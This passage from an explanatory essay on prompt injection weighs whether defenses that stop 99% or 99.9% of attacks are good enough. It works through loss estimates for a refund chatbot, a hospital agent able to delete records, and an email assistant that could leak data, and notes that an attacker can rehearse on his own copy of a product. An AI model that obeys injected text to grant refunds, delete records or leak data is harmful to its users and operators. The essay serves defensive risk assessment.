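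Those who disagree point out that language models have no equivalent fix. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He advises them to make attacks harder, limit the damage, and watch for failed actions, since attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. Trout and colleagues add that strict controls make sense in high-risk sectors such as finance but may be excessive elsewhere.

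The two sides agree on much in practice. David C recommends that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges, an idea he credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. He also says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to deploy an agent whose job requires the risky privileges.

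A small failure rate is acceptable for the shop chatbot described at the start. At 1,000 hostile attempts a day and $20 per wrongly granted refund, the shop loses $73,000 a year with a defense that stops 99% of attempts and $7,300 with one that stops 99.9%. The shop can also cap the number of refunds per day, which limits the damage from a universal attack.

Willison is right about an agent that could delete a hospital's records. Suppose the agent will face 10,000 hostile attempts over its life, and the hospital will accept at most a 1% chance of disaster. Each attempt can then have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about 3 million independent attempts without a breach, and a new universal attack could still make the result irrelevant. The hospital should rely on a design that gives the agent no permission to delete records.

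Whether 99% accuracy is good enough for the email assistant depends on its permissions. If it can only summarize messages and draft replies for its user, and can't leak data in other ways, such as by loading a web link, then an occasional successful injection is probably tolerable. If it can send email only to a list of approved addresses, the middle estimate of the loss is $15.50 per employee per year, which the time saved could easily justify. If it can write to anyone and has access to medical records or merger plans, an average loss of $49,000 per leak is no longer a sensible assumption, and 99% accuracy isn't good enough.

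A company that relies on friction and monitoring also needs to show that they work against the attackers it expects. Asking users to approve each message adds friction, but it stops few attacks if users approve nearly everything. Monitoring failed attempts helps against an attacker who has to practice on the company's own assistant. But if he can buy the same product and practice on his own mailbox, the first email he sends the company may succeed.
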